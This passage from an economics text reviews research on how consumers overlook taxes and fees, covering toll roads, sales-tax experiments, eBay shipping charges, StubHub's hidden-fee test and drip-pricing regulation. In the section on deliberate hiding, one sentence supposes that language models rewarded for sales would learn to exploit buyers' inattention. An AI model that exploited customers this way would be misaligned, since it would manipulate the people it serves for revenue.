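### Electronic tolls

In the supermarket, the tax rate was fixed and only its visibility changed. *E-ZTax* (Finkelstein, 2009) examines what happens when the people who set a charge can respond to its visibility. Operators of American toll roads, bridges and tunnels began to install electronic collection in the late 1980s. Drivers who had paid cash on every trip could now drive through while the system deducted the toll from an account.

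Drivers who paid tolls electronically knew much less about what they were paying than drivers who paid cash. In May 2007, Finkelstein surveyed 214 people at an open-air antiques show who had driven there on the Massachusetts Turnpike. Of those who had paid electronically, 62 percent wouldn't guess the toll until the interviewer pressed them, compared with 2 percent of those who had paid cash. In the end, 85 percent of the electronic payers and 31 percent of the cash payers gave a wrong figure. In an earlier telephone survey of regular users of the Hudson River crossings, 83 percent of electronic payers and 40 percent of cash payers got the toll wrong. People choose how to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in the Massachusetts survey hardly changed after Finkelstein adjusted for age, education, income and other characteristics.

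Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 facilities, averaging 50 years each. By 2005, 87 of them had adopted electronic collection. Tolls grew 2 percent a year on average, but after adoption they grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have. Electronic payments take about 14 years to reach their usual share of 60 percent. By that point, Finkelstein estimates, tolls are 20 to 40 percent higher than they would have been if everyone still paid by hand.

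One reason may be that drivers became less responsive to tolls. Before electronic collection, a 10 percent toll increase reduced traffic by about 0.6 percent. This small effect shrank further as more drivers paid electronically. The result comes from only 33 toll facilities.

The timing of toll increases around elections may also suggest that voters stopped noticing tolls once they were collected electronically. Without electronic collection, authorities were less likely to raise tolls when the state's governor or legislature was up for election. The probability was 2.9 percentage points lower in those years, against an average of 7.7 percent a year. With electronic collection, this difference disappeared. However, the change came almost entirely from years when the legislature was up for election but the governor was not. That is odd if voters had stopped noticing tolls, and it makes the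 election evidence less secure than the evidence that tolls rose.

The facilities also chose when to adopt the technology. If they adopted it because they needed money or had too much traffic, they might have raised tolls anyway. Finkelstein found no unusual change in traffic, revenue or tolls in the years before adoption, and construction projects didn't account for the toll increases. These checks are reassuring but weaker than random assignment would be. The estimates for the fourteenth year are also extrapolations, since the average facility in the data had used electronic collection for only about six years.

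Electronic payers tended to overestimate tolls. Those in Massachusetts who got the toll wrong overestimated it by an average of $1.33, when the average toll was about $1.15. An authority can still gain from this inattention. A driver who thinks a $1.15 toll is $2.50 will probably still think so after it rises to $1.40, so the increase gives her no reason to take another route or complain. Her $2.50 is what Gabaix calls a default value. It can be too high while the weight she puts on the true toll is close to zero, and that low weight makes the toll easy to raise.

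As with the hotel manager's booking page, nobody needs to have planned this. Electronic collection saves labour and may reduce congestion, and those are reasons enough to install it.

### Attention rises with the stakes

Chetty and colleagues argue that people who could work out the tax don't bother because they lose very little by ignoring it. Take someone who spends $1,000 on a product with a price elasticity of 1 and overlooks a 10 percent tax. If she had taken the tax into account, she would have bought about $100 less. The first of those extra purchases is worth almost its full price to her, including tax, and the last falls short by the whole 10 percent. On average she overpays by about 5 percent on the extra $100, so her mistake costs her about $5.

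The loss grows with the square of the tax. A 20 percent tax would lead her to buy $200 too much and overpay by an average of 10 percent on that amount, a loss of $20. If attention takes effort, people should be more attentive to a tax when it is high, when they are spending more, or when they would change their purchases a lot in response.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, tested this with 2,998 online shoppers from the 45 US states with a sales tax. Participants used a slider to give the highest tag price at which they would buy each of 20 household products, such as cleaning supplies. In the first round, one group shopped without tax, another with their city's sales tax, and a third with three times that tax. In the second round, everyone shopped without tax.

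The choices involved real money. About a quarter of the participants received $20. For each of them, the experimenters picked one of the 40 decisions and drew a price at random. If the price was at or below the participant's limit, she bought the product and paid any tax on top. Since her answer couldn't affect the price, she had no reason to misstate her limit.

The weight someone gives a tax follows from how far it lowers the tag price they will accept. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $10.00 for a product without tax. With a 7 percent tax, she should accept a tag price of at most $9.35. If she accepts $9.83, she has counted about a quarter of the tax. Price limits fell by an average of 42 cents between rounds even among people who never faced a tax, and Taubinsky and Rees-Jones corrected for this.

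The average weight was 0.25 with ordinary taxes and just under 0.5 with triple taxes. The 0.25 estimate lies between the supermarket and beer estimates and within their margins of error, but is much more precise. All three of these estimates are below the 0.44 average in Gabaix's survey of inattention. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones also found that people were less attentive to the tax on products under $5 than on more expensive ones.

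About 29 percent of the people who completed the experiment misunderstood which tax applied, and Taubinsky and Rees-Jones left them out. These people hardly reacted to the taxes, so including them would have made the underreaction look greater. Slightly more people misunderstood the triple tax than the ordinary one, but the main results held even under pessimistic assumptions about who had dropped out. It is harder to rule out that the word "triple" in the instructions drew attention to the tax because it was unusual, regardless of the money involved. The result for cheap products avoids this problem because the instructions were the same at every price.

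Other research is mixed. According to Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, Feldman and colleagues found no significant difference in attention between an 8 percent and a 22 percent sales tax, but their margins of error do not rule out an effect as large as this one. Abeler and Jäger found that people underreacted to complicated changes in an experimental income tax to the same degree whether the changes were large or small. More effort may not have been enough for them to work out the answer. Hoopes and colleagues, however, found that taxpayers look up more information on capital gains when they have more to gain from it. Attention probably rises with the stakes when people can easily work out a cost once they think of it, but this is less certain when the cost is hard to work out.

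A larger charge can leave more money unnoticed even if it draws more attention. At a weight of 0.25, shoppers overlook 5.25 points of a 7 percent tax. At a weight of 0.5, they overlook 10.5 points of a 21 percent tax, twice as many. But the part they notice grows sixfold, from 1.75 points to 10.5, while the tax only triples, so the drop in sales would be much more than three times as large. If someone raised a hidden charge in small steps, customers would hardly react at first. Later they would react to more than the latest increase, because they would start to notice the charge that was already there.

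### How an ignored tax does harm

A tax normally does economic damage by discouraging purchases that would have been worth making. If nobody notices it, nobody is discouraged, so one might conclude that a hidden tax is harmless apart from the money it takes. In some conditions that is correct. For a small tax t on a good that was previously untaxed, Chetty and colleagues derive an approximate loss of

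½ (mt)² × xε / (p + t)

where x is the quantity bought, p the price before tax and ε the price elasticity. The formula assumes that the price before tax stays the same and that people's incomes don't affect how much of the good they want. A tax with a weight of m then does as much damage as a fully visible tax of m times the size. At m = 0.35 the damage is about an eighth of what a visible tax would do, and at m = 0 there is none.

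The conclusion changes when what people buy depends on their income. Suppose someone buys a car without thinking about the tax. She chooses the same car she would have chosen without the tax, then has to cut back on food when the bill arrives. If she had seen the full price, she would have bought a somewhat cheaper car and kept more money for food. An economist who looked only at car sales would conclude that the tax had changed nothing and therefore done no harm, but the buyer has spent too much on the car and has too little left for food. The harm is largest for expensive purchases that people would scale down if they felt poorer.

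Ignoring a tax also affects who bears it. When a visible tax deters buyers, sellers have to lower their prices to keep them. Inattentive buyers don't put sellers under this pressure. Chetty and colleagues compare two markets where a tax reduces demand equally. In the first, buyers see the whole tax but aren't sensitive to price, while in the second they are sensitive to price but count only 30 percent of the tax. For each dollar of tax, sellers lower their price by 75 cents in the first market and by 27 cents in the second. By the same reasoning, it matters whether the government charges the tax to the buyer or the seller. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *When Taxpayers Ignore Less Visible Taxes* (2008) uses the example of a phone plan advertised at $39.99 that costs $47.00 after taxes and fees. If the phone company owed those taxes itself, it could pass them on only by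 raising the advertised price, and would lose customers.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones describe another kind of harm, which arises because some people are more attentive than others. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, plus a $1 tax. It is worth $10.80 to one shopper and $10.20 to another. If both count half of the tax, they compare the product's value with $10.50, so only the first shopper buys it. The tax prevents a purchase that would have created 20 cents of value. If instead the first shopper counts the whole tax and the second ignores it, they still count half of the tax on average and the store still sells one unit. But the buyer is now the second shopper, who values the product less, and the loss rises to 80 cents.

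With a fixed price before tax, the efficiency cost of a tax depends on the average of m², where m is the weight a person gives the tax. This average equals the square of the average weight plus the variance of the weights. If everyone has a weight of 0.25, the average of m² is 0.0625. If a quarter of people count the whole tax and the rest ignore it, the average weight is still 0.25, but the average of m² is 0.25, so the efficiency cost is four times as high. Total sales don't show these differences between people, so Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran an experiment that combined participants' choices with a question asking them to classify their own behaviour. They estimate that the differences at least triple the efficiency cost of ordinary sales taxes.

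### How far the estimates reach

These studies cover toiletries, beer, household products worth up to about $15, and tolls of a few dollars. Overlooking the tax on a deodorant costs a shopper very little, and if attention does rise with the stakes, weights measured on such goods are probably too low for a house or a pension. Chetty and colleagues also note a contrary result for income tax. In 1976 Harvey Rosen compared people's working hours with their wages and tax rates, and found that they responded to the two about equally, as fully attentive people would. But Chetty and colleagues point to problems since found in his method, which compares different people at one time and can't easily separate the effect of wages from other differences between them. People may also overestimate an obscure tax, as many Americans appear to do with the tax on inherited estates.

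Each weight also depends on the assumption, stated by Chetty and colleagues, that people choose well once they see the full price. That assumption could be wrong. A shopper who sees the tax may still misjudge how often she will use the product, or overlook another cost that isn't on the tag. The weight measures how much less she reacts to the tax than to a visible price, so it would not capture a mistake she makes about both.

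## Do sellers move costs to where buyers look least?

American authorities raised tolls faster after drivers began paying electronically, and private sellers have more ways to take advantage of buyers' inattention. They can shift more of a price into the part buyers overlook. Economists tested this on the auction site eBay, where sellers choose the amounts but eBay controls the display. Sellers that control their own display can also show a charge later, as the ticket site StubHub did in a test on its customers.

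### Shipping fees on eBay

In the early 2000s, eBay displayed an auction's current price much more prominently than the shipping charge, although the winner paid both. A careful bidder who values a CD at $12 bids up to $12 when shipping is free and up to $8.01 when it costs $3.99, so the seller gains nothing by moving part of the price into shipping.

In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay* (published in 2006 as *Plus Shipping and Handling*), Hossain and Morgan tested whether real bidders do this. They bought four new copies each of ten music CDs and ten Xbox games and sold them in 80 auctions. Two copies of each item had a minimum total price of $4, and the other two had a minimum of $8. Within each pair, one auction had a higher opening bid and the other a higher shipping charge. A coin toss decided which would end first, and the other ended a day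 later.

| Items | Minimum total | Shipping charges compared | Pairs where higher shipping earned more | Average gain when both copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | $4 | $0 and $3.99 | 9 of 10 | $1.79 |
| Xbox games | $4 | $0 and $3.99 | 7 of 10 | $0.71 |
| CDs | $8 | $2 and $6 | 4 of 10 | $0.72 |
| Xbox games | $8 | $2 and $6 | 10 of 10 | $4.11 |

Higher shipping charges usually brought in more money, except for CDs with an $8 minimum. Among the ten pairs of those CDs, the copy with higher shipping earned more in four pairs and less in four, and neither copy sold in the other two.

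The $8 minimum was more than half the retail price of the CDs, whereas the minimum in the other three groups was under 30 percent. Sellers on eBay also usually charged $3 to $4 to ship a CD and $5 to $6 to ship an Xbox game, so $6 shipping would have looked normal for a game but high for a CD. Either fact might explain why the CD buyers noticed the shipping charge, but Hossain and Morgan proposed these explanations after seeing the results. When they tested the idea that bidders are less likely to ignore shipping when it is larger or makes up more of the price, two of its four predictions held.

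The low opening bids might also explain the gains, even if bidders did not overlook shipping. Auctions that opened at a low price attracted bids sooner, and in 29 of 38 pairs the auction with the earlier first bid earned more.

Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied whether the shipping charge was disclosed as well as its size. Raising a hidden charge increased revenue. When the charge was low, the seller did better by disclosing it. Differences in the number of bidders didn't explain these results. An earlier version of the paper reports that moving part of the price into shipping had no effect on revenue if bidders could plainly see the charge.

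Bidders who can't see a shipping charge probably assume a typical one. Sellers who charge less than that gain by disclosing the charge, as the cheap hotels do in Milgrom's argument, while sellers who charge more gain by hiding it. When eBay later began to display shipping charges prominently, high charges stopped benefiting sellers, and sellers' average revenue seems to have risen. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the new display caused the rise, but if it did, hiding charges had helped individual sellers while hurting sellers as a group.

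### What ordinary eBay sellers did

Economists set the prices in Hossain and Morgan's auctions, but Einav, Kuchler and colleagues (2011), in *Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets*, studied 2009 listings by professional and semi-professional sellers. They found 6,655 cases in which a seller auctioned the same item with different shipping fees. For each extra dollar of shipping, the winning bid fell by only 70 to 80 cents.

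This corresponds to an attention weight of 0.7 to 0.8, much higher than the estimates for sales tax. eBay's more prominent display may be one reason. The sellers also chose when to change their fees, so differences in demand may have affected the estimate.

Free shipping separately raised the total price by about $3 on average, partly because eBay moved these listings up in its search results. A seller who started charging for shipping therefore lost about $3 and gained back 20 to 30 cents for each dollar of the fee, so the fee had to reach $10 to $15 before the seller came out ahead. Einav and colleagues conclude that sellers who charged less than about $10 would have earned more by charging either nothing or a higher fee.

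So some sellers had not found the most profitable way to use their customers' inattention, even though they could change a fee at almost no cost. They could also have read about it in Newswise's *Maximizing Sales on eBay*, a press release about the 2006 study, which presented low opening bids and high shipping charges as a way to boost profits.

A seller may have charged a lot for shipping to reduce eBay's commission rather than to exploit inattentive buyers. Until shortly before the study by Einav and colleagues, eBay took its commission on the winning bid but not on the shipping fee. At a commission of 9 percent, a seller who moved a dollar from the bid to the shipping fee would save nine cents even if every buyer noticed.

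### StubHub's test of late fees

StubHub ran much the same test as the hotel manager who compares two booking pages. People resell tickets on StubHub at prices they choose, and in 2015 buyers paid a fee of about 15 percent on top. StubHub had included this fee in every displayed price since January 2014. In August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version of the site that showed the fee only at checkout. These visitors would see a ticket listed at $100 and learn at checkout that it cost $115.

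*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports the results, which cover several million users over ten days. Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21 percent more than those who saw it upfront. They were 14.1 percent more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent 5.4 percent more. If the upfront version had 1,000 buyers spending $100 each, the late version would have 1,141 buyers spending about $105 each, raising revenue from $100,000 to roughly $120,000.

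The more expensive tickets were for better seats, and buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to choose rows A to D, at the front. A percentage fee adds more to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so hiding it also hides part of the cost of trading up. With a 15 percent fee, moving from a $100 seat to a $200 seat appears to cost another $100 but costs $115. The 5.4 percent figure probably understates this effect, because showing the fee late also brought in people who would otherwise have bought nothing, and they tend to choose cheaper tickets.

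Every StubHub buyer saw the full price before paying, unlike a driver who never looks at her toll account. Many changed their minds at that point. Visitors in the late-fee group were 19 percent more likely to select a ticket, but 45 percent less likely to complete the purchase at the last step. They still bought more often overall because so many more of them reached that step.

Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back to the listings after seeing the total. Those who did had to work out the fee for each ticket or click through to checkout again. The late-fee group was also twice as likely as the other group to view three or more tickets. Hiding the fee thus made it harder to compare prices, even for people who knew about it.

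Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little. Showing fees late raised spending by about 15 percent among people who had visited at least ten times, compared with about 21 percent among new visitors. Frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways, but StubHub created a better comparison on September 1, when it began showing fees late to everyone. Half of the visitors had already seen fees late for ten days, and the other half were seeing them late for the first time since the test began. If experience had taught the first group to expect the fees, the second group should have spent more. Among people who had bought during the test, the two groups' spending did not differ over the next three months.

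Everyone who logged in during the first half hour of the test saw the fees late, and StubHub assigned too many users of one browser and operating system to that version. Blake and colleagues left out both groups, about a third of the traffic, though including them doesn't change the main results. A more serious concern is that both versions drew on the same stock of tickets. If showing fees late only made people buy sooner, those buyers would have left fewer tickets for the other group, making the effect look larger than it was.

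An earlier test avoids this problem. In 2012, when StubHub normally showed fees late in the purchase, the company showed them upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Everyone looking at a given match saw the same version. Visitors were about 12 percent less likely to buy when the fees were upfront, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. They also chose tickets lower in the price range.

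Hiding a fee until the end of a purchase does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers began a purchase, but more of them dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues argued that hidden fees do little online, where people often have one product in mind and can easily cancel. StubHub's customers could cancel easily too, but they were choosing among many seats at different prices, which may be why the fee affected them more.

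After StubHub switched to showing its fees late in the purchase, sellers' listings shifted towards the front rows, and the share with a round list price rose by about 5 percentage points. Both changes make sense if buyers are looking at the list price without the fee. But this comparison over time has no control group, and the events on sale changed between August and the autumn, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment on buyers.

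### What happens when a law limits the hidden charge?

If sellers can move costs to where buyers don't look, a law that limits one hidden charge might only move the cost somewhere else. Models of hidden fees differ on whether this happens. In one, suppose a hotel charges $80 for a room and $20 for extras, all its guests are myopic, and a new law caps the extras at $15. Competition raises the room rate to $85, and guests still pay $100. In the model of bank accounts, customers keep the whole saving.

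The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 made it possible to test these predictions. It limited several fees on American consumer credit cards but did not cover small-business cards. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared changes in the two kinds of card, using data on 160 million accounts. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both kinds equally, which matters because the law came during a financial crisis.

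The limits reduced the cost of borrowing by 1.6 percent of the average balance per year, or $16 on a balance of $1,000. Borrowers with credit scores below 660 saved more than $53 on the same balance. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that banks made up for this by charging more interest or lending less, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

Banks seem to have absorbed the loss, as the bank-account model predicts. A March 2014 version of *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* attributes the result to limited competition and the low salience of the fees. If banks had been keeping the fee income as profit instead of using it to lower interest rates, they had no discount to withdraw.

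The evidence on interest and lending doesn't cover every place where a cost could reappear. A bank could spend less on customer service, for example, and neither measure would show it. A 2013 version of the study also leaves open the law's longer-run effects on investment and industry structure.

The CARD Act also required banks to tell borrowers how much interest they would save by paying off their balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. The notice increased the share of accounts making the 36-month payment by only 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7 percent, and had no detectable effect on total payments. The limits and the notice dealt with different problems, so their effects aren't directly comparable. But the limits saved money even for borrowers who never read their statements, which the notice couldn't do because borrowers had to read it and act on it.

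### Rules that put fees in the headline price

The United States and Britain have both adopted rules against leaving mandatory fees out of advertised prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first proposed a rule for the whole economy, then narrowed it to two industries fourteen months later, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) bars sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging from advertising prices that omit mandatory fees and from misrepresenting what a fee is for.

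The rule took effect in May 2025. By mid-2026, the FTC had sent warning letters about missing fees to 97 car dealerships and 13 companies that provide software for managing rental property. Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces $10 Million Settlement with Ticket Sale Website* reports that the FTC was also in the early stages of work on a possible rule for rental housing.

Britain's ban applies more widely. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a seller that invites a customer to buy must include all mandatory fees, taxes and delivery costs in the price from the start. The law treats drip pricing, or revealing these charges one by one, as automatically unfair. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) therefore doesn't have to show that the practice would have affected an average customer's decision. Since April 2025, the CMA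 has also been able to impose fines without going to court.

The CMA imposed its first fine for breaching consumer law in April 2026, when the AA and BSM driving schools had to pay £4.2 million and refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learner drivers (TLT, *CMA issues first fine for breach of consumer law*). In June, StubHub UK agreed to refund over £590,000 to more than 50,000 customers and pay a fine of about £900,000 (Slaughter and May, *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit*). The average refund was about £10 in the first case and £12 in the second. Few people would go to much trouble over such amounts, so it is easier for these fees to last until a regulator steps in.

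Fines and refunds are evidence that some sellers broke the rules, but they don't measure how much the rules save buyers. The Consumer Federation of America's *FTC Junk Fees Rule Takes Effect Today* puts the American rule's savings at $11 billion over ten years, but this is a forecast.

If the effects in StubHub's experiment hold in reverse, showing the fee upfront would reduce sales by about 12 percent and total spending by about 17 percent. Buyers would save largely by buying fewer tickets or choosing cheaper seats, and the fee itself could stay as high as before.

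Both rules cover mandatory charges. A seller might respond by turning a mandatory fee into an optional one that few customers decline, or by cutting back on something that isn't part of the price. Under the theory of shrouding, sellers have a reason to do this, but we can't tell from the enforcement cases how often they do.

### Deliberate hiding or trial and error?

The FTC's case against StubHub contains the most direct claims about intent. In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle charges that it had broken the American rule in May 2025. The FTC alleged that StubHub did not show the total price on the first three screens where customers saw prices, including for National Football League tickets just before the league announced its schedule. According to Front Office Sports (2026), the government alleged in its complaint that StubHub "publicly supported the FTC's fees rule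 while privately planning to violate it" because it expected heavy traffic from the announcement.

These are allegations in a case that never went to trial. In FOX 35 Orlando's *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing*, a company spokesperson disputes the FTC's view and says the settlement covers a limited number of transactions over three days. If the complaint is right, StubHub knew that hiding the fee was profitable and hid it when doing so would bring in the most money.

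The 2015 experiment is better documented but harder to classify. StubHub built a page that hid the fee, measured what the page earned, and adopted it the day after the test ended. But StubHub didn't need to know why the page earned more. Late fees would also have done better in the test if customers had simply liked a cleaner page. StubHub also didn't always follow its test results. The 2012 test suggested that upfront fees reduced sales, yet the company introduced them in January 2014 and kept them for more than a year and a half.

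The people who resold tickets on StubHub didn't control how the site displayed its fee. Someone with front-row seats only had to notice that such seats were selling well there to have a reason to list them. A hidden charge can therefore change what a whole market offers even when most of the sellers had no part in hiding it.

Trial and error also requires enough data to tell a real gain from chance. The eBay sellers who varied their shipping fees had an average of 18 listings for each item, and auction prices for identical goods vary a good deal. With so few sales, a seller could easily miss a gain of 20 to 30 cents for each dollar of shipping. StubHub had several million visitors and could measure its gain in ten days. Sellers are more likely to discover buyers' inattention by trial and error when they can run large, quick tests, and the same should hold for language models that developers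 reward for sales.

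## Which features do people overlook?

A seller can find out which charges its customers overlook by testing different ones. Several economists have also proposed formulas meant to predict this from the prices alone. The formulas differ on the basic question of whether a large difference between options on a feature makes people more or less sensitive to that feature.

Suppose two phone plans differ only in cost. Plan A costs $20 a month plus a $3 fee, and plan B costs $25 a month plus a $1 fee. Plan A is cheaper overall, at $23 against $26, but its fee is higher, so a customer will choose plan B only if she gives the fee too much weight compared with the price.

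### Contrast with the average

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) begins with a shopper choosing between two red wines, a French syrah at $20 and an Australian shiraz at $10. She thinks the French wine is about 50 percent better, but it costs twice as much, so she buys the Australian one. Later she finds the same wines in a restaurant at $60 and $50. The French wine still costs $10 more, but that is now a difference of only 20 percent, and she orders it.

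Their model explains this with two principles. A feature is more salient the further it is from the average of the options, which they call ordering. A given gap is also less salient when all the amounts are larger, which they call diminishing sensitivity. One formula with both properties is

salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the amount of the feature in one option and ā is its average across the options. In the shop, the salience of price is 0.14 for the French wine and 0.20 for the Australian. If their qualities are in the ratio of 3 to 2, the salience of quality is only 0.09 and 0.11, so price stands out. In the restaurant the figures for price fall to 0.04 and 0.05, and quality stands out.

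The more salient feature of each option gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other feature gets 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ lies between 0 and 1. A lower δ means that salience distorts the choice more. At δ = 1 both features count in full, and at δ = 0.5 the weights are 1.33 and 0.67. These weights work like the attention weight m, except that they depend on the other options available.

Bordalo and colleagues mainly compare quality with price, but the formula also works for two kinds of cost. The average price of the two phone plans is $22.50 and the average fee is $2.

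| Plan | Price | Fee | Salience of price | Salience of fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $3 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| B | $25 | $1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The fee stands out in both plans because a $2 gap is large for fees of this size. At δ = 0.5, the customer treats the $2 gap in fees as if it were $2.67 and the $5 gap in price as if it were $3.33, so she still chooses plan A. If δ is below 0.4, she chooses plan B and pays $3 too much.

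A small fee is therefore not necessarily hidden in this model, because only proportions matter. Fees of 3 cents and 1 cent would be just as salient as fees of $3 and $1, which is hard to believe. Bordalo and colleagues mention a variant that adds a constant to the formula's denominator, which would make very small amounts less noticeable, but they don't use it for their main results.

### A wider range, more weight or less

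Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that people concentrate on the features in which their options differ most. Someone comparing life in California and the Midwest, for instance, may think mostly about the weather, and forget the many things that affect her happiness about equally in both places. In their model, she chooses the option with the highest value of

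g(Δ₁)v₁ + g(Δ₂)v₂ + … + g(Δₙ)vₙ

where v is the value of a feature and Δ is its range, meaning the difference between its highest and lowest values among the options. The weight g rises with the range.

*A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) uses the same formula with a weight w that falls as the range widens. A $10 discount seems smaller to someone spending $1,000 than to someone spending $100, and a $5,000 difference in salary seems smaller when the jobs on offer pay from $68,000 to $153,000 than when they all pay about $110,000. Bushong and colleagues also assume that w falls more slowly than the range grows, so a gap that spans the whole range always feels larger when the range is wider.

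The two plans differ by $5 in price and by $2 in the fee. Neither focusing nor relative thinking can lead the customer to choose plan B. Focusing gives each dollar of price more weight than each dollar of the fee, so the larger gap also gets the larger weight. Relative thinking does the reverse, but w is assumed to fall slowly enough that the $5 gap still feels larger than the $2 gap. Kőszegi and Szeidl prove that focusing never causes a mistake when someone chooses between two options that each have one advantage. If customers faced with only these two plans chose plan B, that would be evidence against both theories and for salience theory.

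A third plan can change the choice even if nobody would buy it. For illustration, suppose that g equals the range and w equals 1 divided by the square root of the range. Both functions satisfy the models' assumptions. The last two columns give the felt size of plan A's price advantage, then of plan B's fee advantage.

| Plans on offer | Price range | Fee range | Focusing | Relative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
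| A and B | $5 | $2 | 25 and 4, chooses A | 2.24 and 1.41, chooses A |
| A, B and a plan at $40 plus $3 | $20 | $2 | 100 and 4, chooses A | 1.12 and 1.41, chooses B |
| A, B and a plan at $25 plus $21 | $5 | $20 | 25 and 40, chooses B | 2.24 and 0.45, chooses A |

If customers are relative thinkers, the company that sells plan B should add a very expensive plan, which makes a $5 price difference seem small. If customers instead focus on features that vary widely between plans, the company should add a plan with a very high fee, which makes them think about fees.

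The theories also make different predictions about costs split into instalments. Kőszegi and Szeidl describe a customer who can pay $899 for a laptop now or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. They treat each month's payment as a separate feature and give more weight to features with a wider range, so each dollar of the $899 counts more than each dollar of a $39 payment. If it counts over about 4 percent more, the customer chooses the instalments and overpays by $37. Under relative thinking, the small payments get the higher weight, so she pays at once.

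The same applies to fees. Suppose plan A has a base price of $20 and a single $8 fee, for a total of $28, while plan B costs $25 with no fees. With the functions in the table, both theories predict that the customer will correctly choose plan B. The company selling plan A then splits the $8 fee into eight different $1 fees. Under focusing, the felt size of the fees drops from 64 to 8, below the 25 for plan A's lower base price, and the customer switches to plan A. Under relative thinking, the felt size of the fees rises from 2.83 to 8, and the customer is even surer of plan B.

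Kőszegi and Szeidl suspect that this is partly why banks, card issuers and phone companies charge so many small fees. They admit that their theory doesn't determine what counts as a separate feature. The laptop seller could describe the instalments as $1.28 a day, and a friend could remind the customer that they add up to $936. Either might change how she thinks about the payments, but describing them as 0.09 cents a minute probably wouldn't. The prediction about splitting a cost depends on customers accepting the split.

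### Whether a feature is worth the trouble

The models so far assume that a person has already seen all the figures. Two other theories address which figures she would bother to look at.

Gabaix, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, assumes that people simplify a decision by considering "only the variables of first-order importance". In a draft of the same work, Gabaix (2011) sets a benefit of thinking that is quadratic against a cost that is linear. For a single feature, suppose that the loss from giving it a weight of m is ½Λ(1 − m)², where Λ measures how much the feature is likely to matter, and that attention costs κm. The total is lowest at

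m = 1 − κ/Λ if Λ is greater than κ, and m = 0 otherwise.

The person ignores a feature completely if it is likely to matter less than some threshold. Above the threshold, her attention increases with the feature's importance but never quite reaches 1.

How much a feature is likely to matter depends largely on how much it varies. The two phone plans' prices have a variance of 6.25, and their fees have a variance of 1. If we use these variances as Λ and set κ to 2, the customer gives the price a weight of 0.68 and ignores the fee. If thinking is easier, so that κ is 0.5, the price gets a weight of 0.92 and the fee 0.5. In this example the sparsity model gives the price more weight than the fee, as the focusing model does.

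However, the customer has to decide what to look at before she knows what she'll find, so her attention depends on how much she expects a feature to vary. She can miss a very large fee if she has no reason to expect a large one. Under focusing or salience theory, she would notice the same fee because of its size.

In the *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"* (2014), Gabaix explains that when a person ignores a feature, the default value she assumes for it is typically its expected value. A company that charges more than usual, like the eBay sellers with high shipping charges, therefore gains from customers who don't check.

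The formula fits the finding that shoppers are more attentive to larger taxes, but it overstates the increase. Tripling a tax multiplies Λ by nine, so shoppers who give an ordinary tax a weight of 0.25 should give the triple tax a weight of about 0.92. In the experiment by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, the weight on the triple tax was just under 0.5. Differences between people could explain some of the gap. If a quarter of shoppers always count the tax and many of the others find it very hard to work out, the average weight will rise more slowly than the formula predicts for one person.

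The other theory is rational inattention, which Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. It treats information as something people buy, at a cost that rises with how much the information reduces their uncertainty. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what this implies for choices between a few options. If a customer has no reason to favour either plan before she looks into them, then

P(customer picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)/λ))

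where v is the true value of a plan and λ is the price of a unit of information. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model's. Plan A is $3 better than plan B. If λ is 1, she chooses it 95 percent of the time. If λ is 3 she does so 73 percent of the time, and if λ is 10 only 57 percent.

This version of the theory predicts that people will make mistakes, but not that the mistakes will be about the fee. The customer can learn about the total cost directly, and a dollar of the fee affects the total as much as a dollar of the price. To explain why people overlook fees, we have to add that she learns about each feature separately, or that some features are harder to learn about, as when a firm puts its fee on a hard-to-find web page. If she learns about features separately, she will spend her effort on those that vary most. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in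 Economic Choice*, point out that rational inattention then makes a similar prediction to focusing, because a wide range is a sign that a feature could matter a lot.

### When every plan has the same fee

Now suppose plan B also charges $3, so that the plans cost $23 and $28. The average fee is $3, the contrast with the average is zero for both plans, and the range is zero. Because the fees are the same, they don't affect the comparison, whatever weight the customer gives them.

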